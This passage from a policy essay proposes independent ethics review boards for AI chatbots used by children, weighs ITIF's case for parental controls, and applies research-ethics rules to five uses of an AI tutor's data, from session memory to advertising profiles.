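Companies could reasonably complain about the cost and delay of reviews. A chatbot may change many times a year, and a start-up or a school would find repeated reviews harder to afford than a large company would. Medical research partly solves this problem by letting one experienced member of a review board approve minor changes to a low-risk study. A board for AI products could reserve full review for changes that matter to children, such as turning on memory or starting to train on chats.

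The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has pointed out that a company may be criticized for testing a new feature on half its users, but not for giving the same untested feature to everybody, even though the full launch exposes more people and the company learns less from it. If companies needed approval only for experiments, they would have a reason to stop experimenting. The board should therefore review the launch of a risky feature, whether or not the company calls it an experiment.

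Expertise is harder to supply. Hospital board chairs disagreed about the risk of an allergy skin test, and they would probably disagree more about the risk of a chatbot's memory. A board for these products would need members who understand child development and data security, and at least one who has worked with abused children.

The board must also be independent of the companies that pay for it. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that it had sent a fake study of a surgical gel to three commercial review boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. An AI company that could choose its own board would have a reason to look for one like the board that approved the study. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the boards and publishing their decisions.

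### The case for parental controls

ITIF would leave more of these decisions to parents. It wants companies to give parents controls for usage time, privacy and content that are easy to find and adjust. It also wants Congress to require a "child flag", an optional setting that lets a parent mark a device as a child's so that apps and websites can recognize it. This would meet much of Daly's objection, because a chatbot company could learn that a user was a child without asking for a face scan or an ID. ITIF also supports rules for particular dangers, such as requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

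ITIF opposes banning chatbots for minors and banning targeted advertising, and criticizes Markey's bill for forbidding all ads. It argues that advertising pays for free services, so banning it would hurt poorer families most. This concern is fair, because a ban could leave some children with an excellent paid tutor and others with none.

Its alternative, labeling paid content, would probably do little for young children. ITIF argues in the same report that most users ignore warning labels and that children don't always understand disclosures. A 10-year-old whose tutor recommends a particular calculator may trust the tutor even if the recommendation is labeled "sponsored."

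Parental controls work best on what parents can observe. A father can see that his son is tired from chatting late at night and set a time limit, but he can't see what a company infers from the chats or what its model has memorized. ITIF also recognizes that some parents don't have their children's best interests in mind, which is partly why it objects to the CHATBOT Act's logs of children's conversations. External limits on what companies may keep would protect those children better than another setting for their parents to manage.

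### An illustration: five uses of a tutor's data

The research rules don't apply to an ordinary commercial tutor, but suppose a company had to bring its AI tutor for 12-year-olds to a review board under Subpart D. The board would judge each use of the children's messages separately, as it judges each procedure in a medical trial.

| Use of the messages | Risk | Direct benefit to the child | What the research rules would ask |
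|---|---|---|---|
| Session memory | Minimal if the company protects the messages and soon deletes them | The tutor can follow the conversation | Section 404: one parent's permission and the child's assent |
| Long-term memory | Minimal for a list of math mistakes, higher for notes about family or mood | Clear for schoolwork, doubtful for the rest | Section 404 for the list; section 405 for the notes, if the benefit justifies the risk |
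| Safety research | Minimal if the researchers can keep the chats confidential, otherwise higher | Little, since the results mostly help other children | Section 404, or section 406 with both parents' permission |
| General training | Depends on what the model could reveal | Almost none | A good reason to use children's chats, then section 404 if the risk is minimal |
| Advertising profiles | More than minimal | None | Refusal |

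Session memory is the easiest case. The company would still have to explain it to the child in a way she could follow.

For long-term memory, the board would compare each kind of note with the alternatives. The note about the girl's quarreling parents would fail, because a list of her math mistakes would help her almost as much with far less risk. A note that a boy's father has died might pass in a chatbot he uses for everyday conversation, where he could be hurt repeatedly if the chatbot forgot. One parent would have to give permission and the boy would have to agree. His refusal would be final, because he could still mention his father whenever he wanted. If the company still had the note when he turned 18, it would have to ask for his own consent before continuing to use it.

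The board would be stricter about safety research than Markey's bill, which would let a company use minors' chats to find and fix risks without asking anyone. The board would ask who would read the chats and whether the children could be identified. It could waive both parental permission and the child's assent if the risk was minimal and the researchers could not practicably ask every family.

Chats about self-harm are harder, because a leak could do serious damage. If the board found that the research posed a minor increase over minimal risk, section 406 would limit it to children with the condition under study and ordinarily require both parents' permission. The permission requirement would exclude many teenagers who hide self-harm from their parents, and it is especially important for a safety system to recognize them. The board might replace parental permission with another safeguard,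 such as having an independent counselor talk to each of these teenagers before the researchers use the chats.

Markey's bill would forbid general training on children's chats, but a board might allow it if the company explained why it needed them, removed identifying details, and showed that the model did not reproduce the children's messages. Learning how 12-year-olds misunderstand fractions might be a good enough reason, but simply wanting more data would not. The company would then have to tell the parent and child that it might be unable to remove the messages from the model later, and both would have to agree. If the risk was more than minimal, section 406 would not allow the training, because it doesn't study a condition the children have. Section 407 would not allow it just to improve a product, because that section requires a serious problem affecting children.

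The board would refuse the advertising profiles. The risk would be more than minimal by the National Commission's standard, because an advertiser could use a profile to learn when a girl feels worst about her body. More relevant ads would not count as a direct benefit. The company could not ask her parents for permission, even if they would have given it.
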